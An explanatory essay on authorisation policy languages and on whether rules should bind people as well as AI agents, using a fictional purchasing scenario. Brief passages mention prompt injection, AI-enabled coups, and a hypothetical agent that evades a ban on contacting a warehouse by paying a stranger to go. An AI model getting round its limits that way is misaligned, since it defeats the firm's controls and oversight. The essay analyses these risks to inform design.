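# Authorisation rules that bind people as well as AI agents

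## Authorisation rules and the people and agents they apply to

An authorisation policy is a rule that permits or forbids a person or program to perform an action under stated conditions, written so that software can check it before the action takes effect. Such rules determine who can open a medical record, change a salary or move money out of an account. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe early uses in US Department of Defense systems of the 1960s and 1970s in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, and remark that people still mostly assume the rules apply to a human.

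An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for someone. For example, it might compare suppliers, place an order and pay the invoice without a person stepping in. Most policies that firms write to limit what their agents can do apply only to the agents. Some also limit the people who instruct the agents, approve their work or do the same job alongside them by hand. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on how the rules work.

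### The parts of a policy

A policy has four parts. The subject is whoever or whatever the rule applies to. The action is what the subject wants to do, and the target is what it wants to act on. The condition is a fact that must be true at the time, for example about the hour, the subject's location or the size of a sum. In a hospital example from Hu and colleagues, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department (subject) may view (action) the medical records of heart patients (target). A hospital could add the condition that the nurse is on shift.

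The names vary between systems. A target is also called an "object" or "resource". *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design from the company SuperAgentX, labels the four parts principal, action, resource and context.

Each rule also has an effect, permit or forbid, and a system with many rules needs a way to turn them into one answer. Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon's cloud business AWS developed, has a scheme short enough to state in full. If no rule permits a request, the answer is no. If at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, the answer is yes. One matching "forbid" outweighs any number of permits. (Some systems also hold obligation policies, which require a subject to do something when a stated event occurs.)

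The subject of an authorisation rule can be a person or software. Hu and colleagues define a subject as a human user or a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation standard, defines it as a "user or machine principal". ODRL is a language for the terms on which organisations share data. Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Subjects, Not Authors* that an ODRL rule can apply to a person, a group, an organisation or an agent, though they know of no data-sharing network that has yet applied one to an agent.

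Writing on agents often uses "authorisation" more narrowly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Under this definition, people grant authority and the limits apply to agents. Research prototypes tend to have the same focus. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found only one system that dealt with malicious users when several people or agents share it, and recommended that future designs account for such users.

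### The path of one request

When a program tries to pay an invoice, the attempt first reaches an enforcement point, which is software the action must pass through. The enforcement point sends a description of the attempt to a decision point, which checks it against the rules and returns an answer. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the payment accordingly, and the system writes a record. Chiarelli, in *Authorization Terminology is a Mess*, compares the decision to a court's verdict and enforcement to the police who carry it out. The comparison is useful because the two jobs can sit in different programs, run by different teams, and either can fail without the other.

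Gazitt and colleagues standardise the queries and replies used to authorise a request. A query must contain a subject, an action and a resource, and may add context such as the time of day. The reply is true or false. If it is false, the request "MUST NOT be permitted to go forward". Every subject has an identifier and a type, and a rule can test the type if its author wants to treat people and agents differently.

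The record is most useful for working out afterwards what happened. In the design in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), each decision produces a signed log entry with the agent, the tool it tried to use, the parameters, the decision and the time. The entry has no separate field for the person behind the agent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds the version of the rule and the justification for the decision, which helps if somebody has since changed the rule. *Before the Tool Call* also requires the system to refuse when it cannot find the policy or when the agent's credentials have expired.

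Enforcing an authorisation rule differs from telling an agent what not to do. Lee and Lee tested both approaches on data-sharing agreements that protect certain fields of a document. When the duty to protect those fields appeared only in the model's instructions, the fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases. When software enforced the duty at the point where the model calls a tool, they reached it in 0 of 105. Enforcement covered only the fields that the rule named, and sensitive values elsewhere got through in all 7 cases tried. For people, the equivalent of the written instruction is the staff handbook, which can forbid a payment that the payment system will still make.

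An enforcement point can stop only the actions that pass through it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial gateway between an agent and the remote tools it calls. Once a firm attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule allows. One sample rule grants bulk discounts only to "Platinum" customers who order at least 50 items. The quantity comes from the language model's call, but the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, so the rule uses a fact about a person to limit what an agent can do. Because the gateway checks only its own traffic, it would not stop an employee who enters the same discount on another screen. To cover a person, a firm needs a rule that matches that person and an enforcement point on the route they take.

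### A purchase between two firms

In a made-up purchase, a buying firm has an employee, Ana, who orders equipment, and a finance officer, Ben. Ana has a purchasing agent that acts for her. The supplier has its own agent, which confirms orders and issues invoices, and an employee, Carla, who steps in when an order goes wrong. Both firms' people and agents read and update the same order records. This is a multi-party system, meaning that people and agents who answer to different organisations or interests act on shared resources. The buying firm's one rule about money is that someone other than the requester must approve any payment above 10,000 euros.

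*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the principal who delegates authority, the human operator who approves or monitors on the principal's behalf, and the people whom the agent's actions affect. Here the principal is Ana, or the firm behind her, and the operator is Ben, who approves. Carla is affected by the agent's actions, because she would be left with a warehouse full of laptops if Ana's agent cancelled an order by mistake.

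### Authentication, delegation and approval

Three other checks and grants happen around an authorisation decision, and people often run them together with it.

Authentication establishes who is asking. When Ana logs in with a password and a code from her phone, the system verifies that she is entitled to use the name "Ana". Hu and colleagues reserve the word "authorisation" for the later decision to permit or deny access, such as whether Ana can make a payment. A firm can authenticate Ana correctly and still let her pay an invoice that she should not be able to pay alone.

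Delegation is a principal's grant of some of its authority to another person or an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the grant to an agent as part of the user's authority, given under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. For example, Ana might let her agent order office equipment from approved suppliers until the end of the quarter. This grant covers only some of what she is authorised to do, and it cannot include authority the firm never gave her.

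How the agent identifies itself afterwards matters for the payment rule. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging credentials between services, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the request shows that it is acting for Ana. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from Ana. If Ana's agent uses her login, the system cannot tell that a rule limiting agents applies, so the rule fails even against the agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, proposes work on telling agent identities from human ones and on linking each agent to a specific user. NIST was still asking the public how to handle authority that one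 party exercises "on behalf of" another.

An approval is one person's consent to one action, whereas a policy covers every action that fits its description, including future ones. If Ben approves a payment of 14,000 euros to a supplier and the agent then raises the amount to 19,000, he has not approved the new sum, and a careful system has to detect the change. Zhou and Zhang describe such a system, called SUDP, which ties a user's approval to a standardised description of the operation. A separate custodian keeps the credentials, checks the grant and carries out the matching operation.

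A policy can itself call for an approval, although some designers treat the two as alternatives. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways to control an agent: a person approves each action, a model reviews the actions automatically, or the user writes durable rules in advance about what the agent may spend, send, delete or read. Each durable rule can be set to "allow", "never" or "ask", and "ask" calls for an approval. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also includes an outcome that requires a further authority to agree before the action goes ahead. The buying firm's rule similarly makes approval a condition. Approving is also an action, with Ben as its subject and the payment as its target, so a policy can limit what Ben may approve.

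### The payment rule, written twice

The firm's sentence about 10,000 euros leaves open whom it applies to. In Cedar, the author has to choose. One version limits only agents:

```
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource
)
when   { context.amountInEuros > 10000 }
unless { context.approvedByAnother };
```

The other limits every subject:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay",
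  resource
)
when   { context.amountInEuros > 10000 }
unless { context.approvedByAnother };
```

In Cedar's code, "principal" means the subject that makes the request. When the agent pays, the agent is therefore the principal in the code, even though Ana is the agent's principal in the ordinary sense. "principal is Agent" matches only subjects of type Agent, while "principal" alone matches any subject. The last line refers to a yes-or-no value that the payment system supplies with every request, which is yes if someone other than the requester has approved the payment.

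The set-up includes four more assumptions. A separate rule permits purchasing staff and their agents to pay invoices, because otherwise the default would refuse everyone. The enforcement point is directly in front of the payment system, so both Ana's payments and her agent's pass through it. The agent has its own identity. Ana counts as the requester whether she or her agent submits the payment. This choice matters for separation of duties, the requirement that different people perform different steps of a sensitive task.

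The supplier sends an invoice for 14,000 euros, and Ana's agent tries to pay it. Both versions of the rule stop the payment until Ben approves it, so they restrict the agent in the same way.

Ana gets a message that the payment is waiting for Ben. She opens the payment screen and tries to pay the invoice herself. Jones and colleagues note that neither delegation nor impersonation is involved when a principal acts directly on its own behalf. Ana is doing that here, since she is properly logged in as herself and her job lets her pay invoices. The payment goes through under the agent-only rule, but under the common rule the system refuses her as it refused the agent, and she waits for Ben.

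The agent-only version doesn't make Ana's payment acceptable to the firm. The handbook may still require a second person, and her manager may still reprimand her afterwards. The two versions differ in whether software stops the payment first, which raises three questions. Why should an enforced rule cover Ana at all, when the firm chose her, trains her and can discipline her? If it does cover her, what does this add to accountability (who did it, who must explain it, who bears the consequences) beyond a good log of the agent's actions? And what harm does it do to her and the firm when the supplier is about to cancel the delivery, the invoice is plainly correct, and Ben is on a plane?

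## How a policy system represents a person and limits what they can do

The common version of the payment rule stops Ana only if the payment system represents her with a record, a login session or an identifier. The software checks the rule against that representation, so it cannot control anything she does without going through it. Computer scientists worked out much of this in the 1990s for managing large computer networks, where people and programs shared the administration and had to follow the same rules.

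### Four kinds of rule

At the time, changing how a network-management program behaved usually meant rewriting the program. Sloman (1994), in *Policy Driven Management for Distributed Systems*, described work that kept the rules separate from the programs that followed them, and thought that human managers could use a clear statement of policy too. ("Manager" here means whoever or whatever looks after part of a system. It could be a person who resets passwords or a program that restarts a failed server.)

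Sloman's group at Imperial College London then developed the idea further. *A Policy Based Role Framework for Access Control* (Lupu, Marriott and colleagues, 1995) starts from role theory, in which a role is the set of rights and duties that go with a position. It expresses the rights as authorisation policies and the duties as obligation policies. Each can be positive or negative, which makes four kinds of rule. Some of the examples below come from a later paper, *Reconciling Role Based Management and Role Based Access Control* (Lupu and Sloman).

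| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | The subject may do it | Users who have identified themselves may make a purchase |
| A- | The subject may not do it | Students may not reboot a certain group of workstations |
| O+ | The subject must do it when an event occurs | A nurse must give painkillers to a patient whose temperature exceeds 38°C |
| O- | The subject must not do it, even with permission | Administrator agents on standby must not disable policies |

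A- and O- rules read almost the same in the rulebook, but they are checked in different places. In the Imperial design, security software on the target's machine applies the authorisation rules, while the subject interprets its own obligations. An O- rule, unlike an A- rule, therefore works only if the subject applies it to itself.

Every rule has the same format, with the optional parts in brackets:

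```
policy_id  mode  [trigger]  subject  { action }  target  [when constraint] ;
```

The buying firm's payment rule might look like this:

```
pay_1  A+  purchasing_staff  { pay() }  i:invoices
       when i.amount <= 10000 || i.approved_by_another ;
```

This rule is a permission with a condition, whereas the Cedar version was a prohibition with an exception. Lupu and colleagues allowed for high-level A- rules in theory but left them out of their working system because permissions and prohibitions can contradict each other. They showed that many prohibitions can be rewritten as conditional permissions. The rule's subject is a group, "purchasing_staff", and nothing in the rule depends on whether its members are people.

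The software applies each condition exactly as written, so a mistake in one can stop people from doing their work. One of Lupu and Sloman's examples is meant to let administrators change user profiles outside office hours, but its printed condition requires a time that is both before 08:00 and after 20:00. No such time exists, so the rule would never permit the change. A human reader could tell what was meant from the comment beside the rule.

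### A record, a login and a position

The Imperial framework uses two domains and an adapter to put a person into such a group. A domain is a container for objects, much like a folder on a computer. The "User Representation Domain" is a record of the person that exists whether or not they are logged in. When Ana logs in, the system creates an adapter inside this domain, which is the program through which she gives commands. Her job has its own domain, the "Manager Position Domain", and the rules for the job name that domain as their subject.

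Giving Ana the job means putting her record into the position's container. The position's rules then pass down to her record and from there to the adapter. When she tries to pay an invoice, the adapter sends the request. Security software on the payment system's machine looks up which rules permit the adapter to use the payment system, and a monitor next to that system grants or rejects the request.

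A purchasing agent is already a program, so it needs no stand-in, and the same monitor checks its requests. Lupu and colleagues designed the system to treat such a program and a person's stand-in alike, and for authorisation it does.

The arrangement has practical advantages that have little to do with agents. If Ana moves to the legal department, an administrator takes her record out of the purchasing position and no rule has to change. Two people can hold one position, and one person can hold several. Rules attached to her own record, covering her diary, email and private files, stay with her whatever her job. Lupu and Sloman's later version opens a separate window for each role, so that a user cannot use the rights of one role to do the work of another. (A separate set of rules can govern who edits the rules or assigns people to positions.)

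It also has a weakness, as the name "User Representation" suggests. The rules limit the adapter, and they limit Ana only when she acts through it. If she leaves her desk without logging out and a colleague uses her session, the system applies Ana's rules to the colleague.

### Duties are harder

Obligation policies treat people and automated agents differently. Lupu and colleagues' system turned each obligation rule into a short program and sent it to the automated managers that the rule covered, which ran it when the triggering event occurred. They observe that only people can interpret abstract policies, while programs need rules refined into concrete steps. A person, such as a nurse, cannot be sent a program to run, so for them an O+ rule is an instruction, and its force depends on how their workplace treats instructions.

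Lupu and Sloman wrote obligations for people as well as programs. The obligations for people require security administrators to investigate every run of five failed logins from the same source, users to change their passwords every three months, and nurses to log their handling of drugs.

In one example, a nurse is permitted to give painkillers and obliged to do so when a patient's temperature passes 38°C. A policy system could enforce the permission quite well with a locked drugs cabinet that opens only for nurses. It can't enforce the obligation in the same way, because it can page the nurse when the temperature passes 38°C but can't make her come and give the painkiller.

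This gets more complicated when several people share a role. Every nurse on the ward is permitted to give the drug, but Lupu and Sloman read the duty to give it as shared, so only one nurse, whoever is free, does so. If every nurse gave it, the patient could be overdosed. But the duty to log drug handling falls on each nurse separately. An obligation policy for people has to specify whether a duty is shared or falls on each person, because an authorisation policy doesn't show which is meant.

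### KAoS and its sentences

The Imperial notation led to a policy language called Ponder. A parallel line of work, KAoS, came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which has used it to govern software agents, robots and military networks. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, defines a policy as a precise and enforceable constraint on an actor's "machine-executable" actions in particular circumstances. The actor can be a person, but the action has to be one that a machine can carry out, which excludes most of what people do.

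KAoS also has positive and negative authorisations and obligations, but its negative obligations waive a duty that would otherwise apply, whereas those in the Imperial scheme mean "must not". For example, a negative obligation in KAoS can let a robot that normally has to acknowledge every request leave a particular one unacknowledged.

Rule authors compose policies from menus, as English sentences. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, give the basic form:

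```
[Actor] is [constrained] to perform [controlled action]
which has [any attributes]
```

"Constrained" names one of the four kinds of rule. Many of the published examples concern robots, which must warn people before moving, or may ask for help only from members of their current team. Others concern people. Employees may not use printers that belong to another department. Users may share documents only if they have a credential in common. A radio operator must end a transmission after two hours. Anyone with two or more failed logins in the last five days loses access to the system.

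Each robot or other platform has a component called a Guard, which keeps copies of the relevant policies so that it can apply them without consulting a central server each time. Software on the platform intercepts an action as the actor attempts it, translates it into the vocabulary of the rules and submits it to the Guard for checking. Johnson and colleagues put the delay at around ten milliseconds for an action that needs a check. Actions that no current policy mentions go through unaffected. For the printer rule, the actor would be an employee whose print job is intercepted, and the Guard would check whether the employee's department matches the printer's. The system cannot intercept an employee taking someone else's printout from the tray.

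Rules written by different people eventually conflict. When someone adds a rule to KAoS, the system looks for an existing rule that covers the same actors, actions and circumstances but has the opposite effect. If the two have equal rank, the system rejects the new rule and suggests ways to resolve the conflict. If one ranks higher, both can stay. When an actor later attempts an action, the highest-ranking rules that apply to it determine whether it is allowed.

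KAoS at first ranked rules by numbers that their writers assigned, but people found it hard to pick meaningful numbers or remember how the numbers of different rules compared. Uszok and colleagues therefore added criteria closer to the reasons people give. A rule can outrank another because of who authorised it, because it is newer, because its subject or action falls in a particular class, or because it forbids what the other permits. Rules can also be given named levels such as high, medium and low, and an administrator can move a rule up or down by hand. One of their examples gives a named individual's policies precedence over everyone else's.

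In KAoS, the finance director's permission for an urgent payment could outrank a standing prohibition if the firm ranked rules by author, whereas in Cedar a matching prohibition always wins. Each KAoS domain also has a default for actions that no rule covers. Uszok and colleagues call a domain "tyrannical" if it permits nothing without explicit authorisation and "laissez-faire" if it permits everything not explicitly forbidden. Cedar and most other security software are tyrannical in this sense.

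### Two people, five robots and a pier

Researchers at the institute tested KAoS on a team of people and robots that had to catch an intruder hiding on a cluttered pier, with a fence on one side and water on the other. One person, the Commander, worked remotely through a speech and graphical interface. The other, the Lieutenant, walked the pier among the robots, with a laptop in a backpack and a head-mounted display. The Commander formed two subteams to block the two ways out. One subteam was two robots, one of which was the leader, and the other was the Lieutenant leading two more robots. A fifth robot, the tBot, belonged to neither subteam.

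When a robot found the intruder, the Lieutenant ordered the tBot to make the capture. The system refused the order because the tBot was not on the Lieutenant's team. The Lieutenant had to ask the Commander, who assigned the tBot to the team, and the system then accepted the same order.

An enforced rule stopped the Lieutenant in the middle of an urgent task, though the Lieutenant was not the subject of that rule. The researchers printed four sets of standing rules for the team, thirteen rules in all, covering acknowledgements, progress reports, the chain of command and notifications, and every rule has a robot as its subject. The relevant one forbids a robot to carry out requests from just anybody, and it restrains the Lieutenant only because the tBot won't move.

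The one rule that did cover a person was created during the exercise, when the Commander said aloud that the team leaders must report once their teams were in position. KAoS turned this into an obligation for both leaders, a robot and the Lieutenant. The software could trigger the robot's report when the robot reached its place, but it had to rely on the Lieutenant to report.

This imbalance was deliberate, or at least consistent with what the institute wanted. *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*, by Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues, lists among its requirements that robots must respond to direction from authorised humans whenever required. The exercise showed that a refusal of this kind works on real machines. It was a staged demonstration with no comparison run, so it did not show whether the refusal helped the team catch its intruder.

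Limiting a machine can be a sensible way to limit a person's mistakes. In their robot-control paper, Johnson and Bradshaw's team describe an accident in which an unmanned aircraft followed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the speed restrictions, but the aircraft had no information about them. The team suggest that a policy could have provided an extra check, and the natural place for it would be on the aircraft, whoever gave the command.

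### Prevention and sanction

*Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, by Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari, describes policy systems that enforce rules in advance wherever possible, without needing the consent or even the knowledge of the components they govern. This stops a badly designed or malicious component before it can do harm.

The other tradition studies norms in multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents that each pursue their own goals. *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, explains that researchers on norms study how agents come to recognise and adopt obligations through their own deliberation, which includes weighing incentives and sanctions, whereas a KAoS policy is imposed from outside. Some of the work on norms concerns electronic institutions, which are software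 environments, such as an online auction house, where agents from different owners meet under common rules. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a 2006 paper on these by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, titled "Ubi lex, ibi poena" (roughly, "where there is a law, there is a penalty").

Prevention makes the forbidden act impossible, while sanction leaves it possible but attaches consequences. Writers on electronic institutions often call prevention "regimentation". The common payment rule prevents Ana from paying alone. Under the staff handbook, she faces a reprimand if she does.

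Prevention needs an enforcement point on every route to the act. It works whether or not Ana knows the rule, agrees with it or fears anyone. Sanction needs someone to notice the breach, establish who committed it and impose the consequence. It deters Ana only if she knows about the consequence beforehand and wants to avoid it. Prevention can also be physical. A firm that wants to keep its sales figures internal can prevent access with passwords and door locks. It can also instruct employees not to share the figures, but they would still be able to.

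Software can block a person's action only where that action passes through an enforcement point. For example, it can refuse a payment but cannot stop a call from the person's own phone.

A policy system cannot make a person fulfil an obligation, because the problem is a failure to act, which leaves an enforcement point with nothing to block. The system can remind the person, record that the deadline passed, or penalise them. *Policy Model*, a short set of definitions, distinguishes a "permission guard", which enforces permissions, from an "audit guard", which monitors actions to verify that obligations have been satisfied.

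Software can come closer to enforcing a duty in two common ways. The first is to perform the action itself. For example, a radio could cut the operator's transmission when the two hours are up. This could count as compliance under van Diggelen and colleagues' definition, because an obligation is met once the action has been performed before the deadline, and the subject may delegate it. The second is to make the duty a condition of something the person wants. Lupu and Sloman's users must change their passwords every three months, and a login screen can refuse them until they do. This works because nearly everyone would rather log in, though a user can still choose not to and leave the password unchanged.

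Software can also penalise a person on its own by taking away access, credit or a place in a queue. The KAoS rule about failed logins, for example, withdraws access in response to past conduct. Warning letters, pay cuts and dismissals need a person to carry them out.

### Three things Ana might do

Suppose the buying firm adds two rules to its payment rule, and all three apply to every person and agent in purchasing. Under the new rules, nobody may tell a supplier the most the firm is willing to pay, and anyone who notices an error in an order must report it to Ben the same day.

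Prevention works equally well whether Ana or her agent tries to pay the 14,000-euro invoice, because both have to use the payment system and it has every fact the rule needs. If the firm had left them another way to pay, such as a company card with a high limit, prevention would fail unless the firm added an enforcement point there too.

The firm has a budget of 16,000 euros for the laptops, and Carla would like to know that figure. If Ana types it into the shared order record, software can inspect the entry and reject it, provided it can recognise the figure as the budget. (Lee and Lee's enforcement missed anything the rule had not named.) If Ana tells Carla by phone, the software has nothing to inspect, and the firm can only sanction Ana afterwards if it finds out.

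If Ana's agent can reach the supplier only through tools that the firm controls, every message it sends passes through an enforcement point, and the firm only has to recognise the figure to enforce the rule. For this act, the same rule restricts the agent far more than it restricts Ana, even if the firm enforces it equally diligently on both.

The firm could restore prevention at an earlier point by not letting Ana see the budget. An authorisation rule on reading the figure is easy to enforce. But Ana handles the negotiation, and she would struggle to negotiate well without knowing her own limit.

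**Failing to report an error.** The invoice charges for twelve laptops and the delivery had ten. Ana notices, has a busy afternoon and tells nobody. In the Imperial notation the duty might be:

```
report_1  O+  on error_noticed  purchasing_staff
          { report() }  finance_officer ;
```

The first problem is that the trigger, "error_noticed", is an event in Ana's head. If the delivery records are good, software can compare ten with twelve and send Ben the report itself, without relying on Ana. If the only evidence is her own count of the boxes, the system can't detect that a duty has arisen, so it can't remind her of it. It could prompt her to tick "no errors to report" before each payment. The tick wouldn't prove that she had noticed no errors, though a false one might be useful evidence against her later. A sanction would require someone to show that she knew.

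An agent does better than a person on this third test, though by less than one might think. On the pier, a robot had to notify whoever gave it a task when the task was completed, aborted or failed, and the rule worked because the software could observe all three. The firm could likewise require Ana's agent to report every rejected order. But the enforcement point has about as little access to a mistake that the agent's model has registered only in its reasoning, and that no tool or log reveals, as it has to Ana's count of the boxes. The limit depends on which events software can observe, and people have many more that it can't.

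### People in the specifications for AI agents

Recent specifications for agents do have a place for people, and it is worth looking at what happens to the person in each.

OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* describes how to fit agents into a system that decides permissions from stored relationships, for example that a certain user may edit a certain document. Agents take the same place in these relationships as users, and the same checks work on both. The Imperial group had to represent people as if they were programs, whereas this system was built for users and agents were added later. An agent gets its own identity and only part of its user's access, which the firm can revoke without affecting the user's own. For Ana, the system returns a yes or no on whether she may, for example, pay this invoice. A no stops her if the payment screen runs the check and enforces the result. The checks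 cover permissions and don't impose duties on anyone.

The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API 1.0 also accepts users as subjects, so it would bind Ana and her agent equally if the firm connected both of their routes to it. If the firm connects only the agent's gateway, the API won't restrict any users.

limecloud's *Agent Policy full documentation for LLMs*, a draft specification from May 2026, goes further in its vocabulary. The subject of a decision can be a user, an agent, a service or a session, and the listed types of risk include "human_action", with sending email, submitting a form, purchasing and publishing as examples. That sounds like a rule for people. But a decision under this specification settles whether an agent's action can proceed, so "human_action" seems to mean things that people used to do and an agent now does for them. The runtime, the program that executes the agent's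 actions, does the enforcing. If Ana opens the payment screen and pays by hand, no agent runtime is involved, and the specification doesn't ask anyone to check her.

The policy system can attach obligations to a decision, and these bind software in much the same way as they bind people. A decision can allow something to be published only after a second reviewer has seen it, and the runtime must then wait for the reviewer. If a decision requires approval, the system issues a request that names the approver, the possible responses, an expiry time and a default. When the approver responds, the system should record who they were, when they answered and which option they chose.

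Nothing in this obliges Ben to answer. If he is on a plane and the request expires, the default takes effect, and the specification says that default should be safe. For a payment above the limit, this presumably means that the supplier's 14,000 euros remain unpaid.

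## Reasons for and against binding people as well as agents

The buying firm can make its payment system block Ana as easily as it blocks her agent, but people who design such systems disagree about whether it should.

### The argument from substitution

Under the agent-only payment rule, Ana can pay by hand the invoice that her agent could not. She needn't do anything sly, yet the firm ends up making exactly the payment that it wrote the rule to prevent. The argument from substitution generalises from cases like this:

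1. The rule exists to prevent an outcome.
2. A person can produce the same outcome, on their own initiative or because an agent asks them to.
3. The person's action passes through the same enforcement point as the agent's.
4. So the rule should cover the person too.

The payment rule suits people as well as agents. Firms wanted a second signature on large payments long before they had agents, because one person can misread an invoice or invent a supplier. Ana could do either, and she uses the same payment system as the agents.

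Many rules for agents address problems peculiar to agents, and the argument for binding people as well fails for those rules. In *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock gives four reasons why controls built for people and older software fit agents badly. An agent's run may last minutes, while the credentials that firms issue to software often last much longer and can leak. An agent can read a database table and send it to an outside address before monitoring tuned to human speeds reacts. Text in the data an agent reads can manipulate it into ignoring its instructions. And when an agent calls a tool that calls another agent, the system may lose track of who the work is for.

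Cloudflare's "Trust Ratchet" is designed for these conditions. A run that accesses protected data loses certain capabilities, such as sending to outside addresses, and only a newly authorised task can regain them. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. Once it has read the ledgers, it can no longer contact the processor or vendor support, but it can still post its summary. The same rule would be absurd for Ana, because she would lose the ability to email suppliers after reading a ledger on Monday morning and, unlike the agent, can't be restarted without what she has read.

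Some rules meant for agents can apply to everyone without burdening people. A limit of a hundred payments an hour, meant to stop an agent stuck in a loop, won't affect employees, who can't work that fast. It would also catch a script running under an employee's login, which an agent-only rule would miss.

A person can usually produce the same outcome as an agent, but often only on a smaller scale. Ana could copy suppliers' bank details into an email one at a time, while an agent could copy ten thousand of them in a morning. If the firm is mainly worried about copying on that scale, it loses little protection by exempting Ana from the rule.

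Substitution also requires a person who is willing to make the payment in the agent's place. Once the agent has reported that a rule blocked the payment, Ana knows about the rule and may have to explain why she paid anyway. That is a fairly strong restraint on an honest employee, so an agent-only rule does some good even when a person could get round it. It does very little if Ana has a personal interest in the payment, for example because her brother owns the supplier.

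### Agents that hire people

The assumption that a person's actions reach an enforcement point already fails for phone calls and company card purchases, and it fails more thoroughly when the person is a stranger hired by the agent.

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents find and pay people through an API. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists some of the tasks on offer, including taking a photograph, attending a meeting in person and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. The paper argues that an AI agent that can hire someone gains that person's physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and dealing with other people face to face. It adds that agency law, which governs acting on another's behalf, might count both the human user and the AI as "agents" in one chain of command.

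Suppose the buying firm forbids its agents to contact the supplier's warehouse. Ana's agent needs to find out whether the laptops have left, so it pays a stranger 25 euros to go there and ask. The stranger has no login at the firm and appears in none of its policies, so neither an agent-only rule nor one that also binds the firm's staff can stop the visit. Zhu and Cai observe that an agent can in this way buy physical presence, or access that depends on a human identity, from outside its software's technical boundary. Nothing they reviewed specified a general protocol for recruiting people across institutions, paying them and checking their work.

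Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined a few hundred tasks publicly listed on RentAHuman on one day. About a third had been posted through program interfaces, though people can use those too. The site labelled almost every poster "human", including all those who had used a program interface. Workers therefore could not reliably tell who or what was employing them, and they saw the task but not its purpose. Some tasks involved account fraud, impersonation or getting round login checks. The clearest evidence of abuse pointed to people who used the interface to automate it. There were only hints of agents acting on their own, such as an account called "Cursor Agent" that was handing out parts of a larger job.

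Rules can also be enforced one step earlier, when someone posts a task and funds it. The firm can forbid its agents to do either, and the marketplace can screen incoming tasks. The substitution argument is very strong here. Screening only agents would be close to useless, because an automated browser session looks like a person and because people post abusive tasks too. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven screening rules on every task, whoever had posted it, and flagged about a sixth of the tasks with hardly any false alarms. The rules would probably do worse in practice, since the two researchers wrote them after labelling the same tasks by hand, and a fraudster who knew the rules would choose other words. Even so, they would add screening that the site lacked.

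So a rule about hiring should cover whoever does the hiring, and ordinary law has to deal with whoever takes the job.

### The argument from amplified power

The substitution argument is about a person who does an agent's job by hand. A second argument is about a person who orders agents to do everything and so never opens the payment screen.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group seize control of a government, even in an established democracy. Taking over a country used to require the cooperation of a great many people, some of whom might refuse. If AI systems can do those people's work, their refusals no longer matter. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden in a system that others trust, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

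Soldiers' unwillingness to follow orders acted as something of a check in Seoul on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to seize the National Assembly. Special forces soldiers withdrew, and some bowed in apology to the legislators. In *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, Parsons (2025) points out that the declaration was legally defective but that ordinary soldiers could not have known it that night, so one could argue that the law required them to carry on. Parsons thinks they were obliged to refuse anyway, but concedes that allowing any disobedience carries a risk of misuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that human control was necessary to avoid a nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI could leave room for this kind of disobedience.

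Suppose a firm's finance director wants to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. The director once needed one colleague to register the supplier, another to match an invoice to an order and a third to release the money, and any of them might have questioned it. Three agents can now do those jobs, each within its own limits. Tightening those limits won't help much if the director sets up all three agents. The firm needs a rule that binds the director, for example that nobody may release money to a supplier that they or their agents registered.

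Rules can also constrain the person in command through the agent, as when the robot on the pier refused the Lieutenant's order. Anthropic does this in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It observes that illegitimate grabs for power have needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is on a short list of things Claude should never do, whatever its instructions. In less flagrant cases, Claude should judge whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

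An agent's refusal applies wherever the agent is used and doesn't require an enforcement point for the commander. Its weakness is that whoever trains the agent can shape what it refuses. An essay in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler in order to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, objects to the comparison with a soldier's refusal, because people reserve conscientious objection for beings with genuine moral commitments. That seems to matter more for how one describes the refusal than for whether it works, since the director's payment stays unpaid whatever the agent's reason for refusing.

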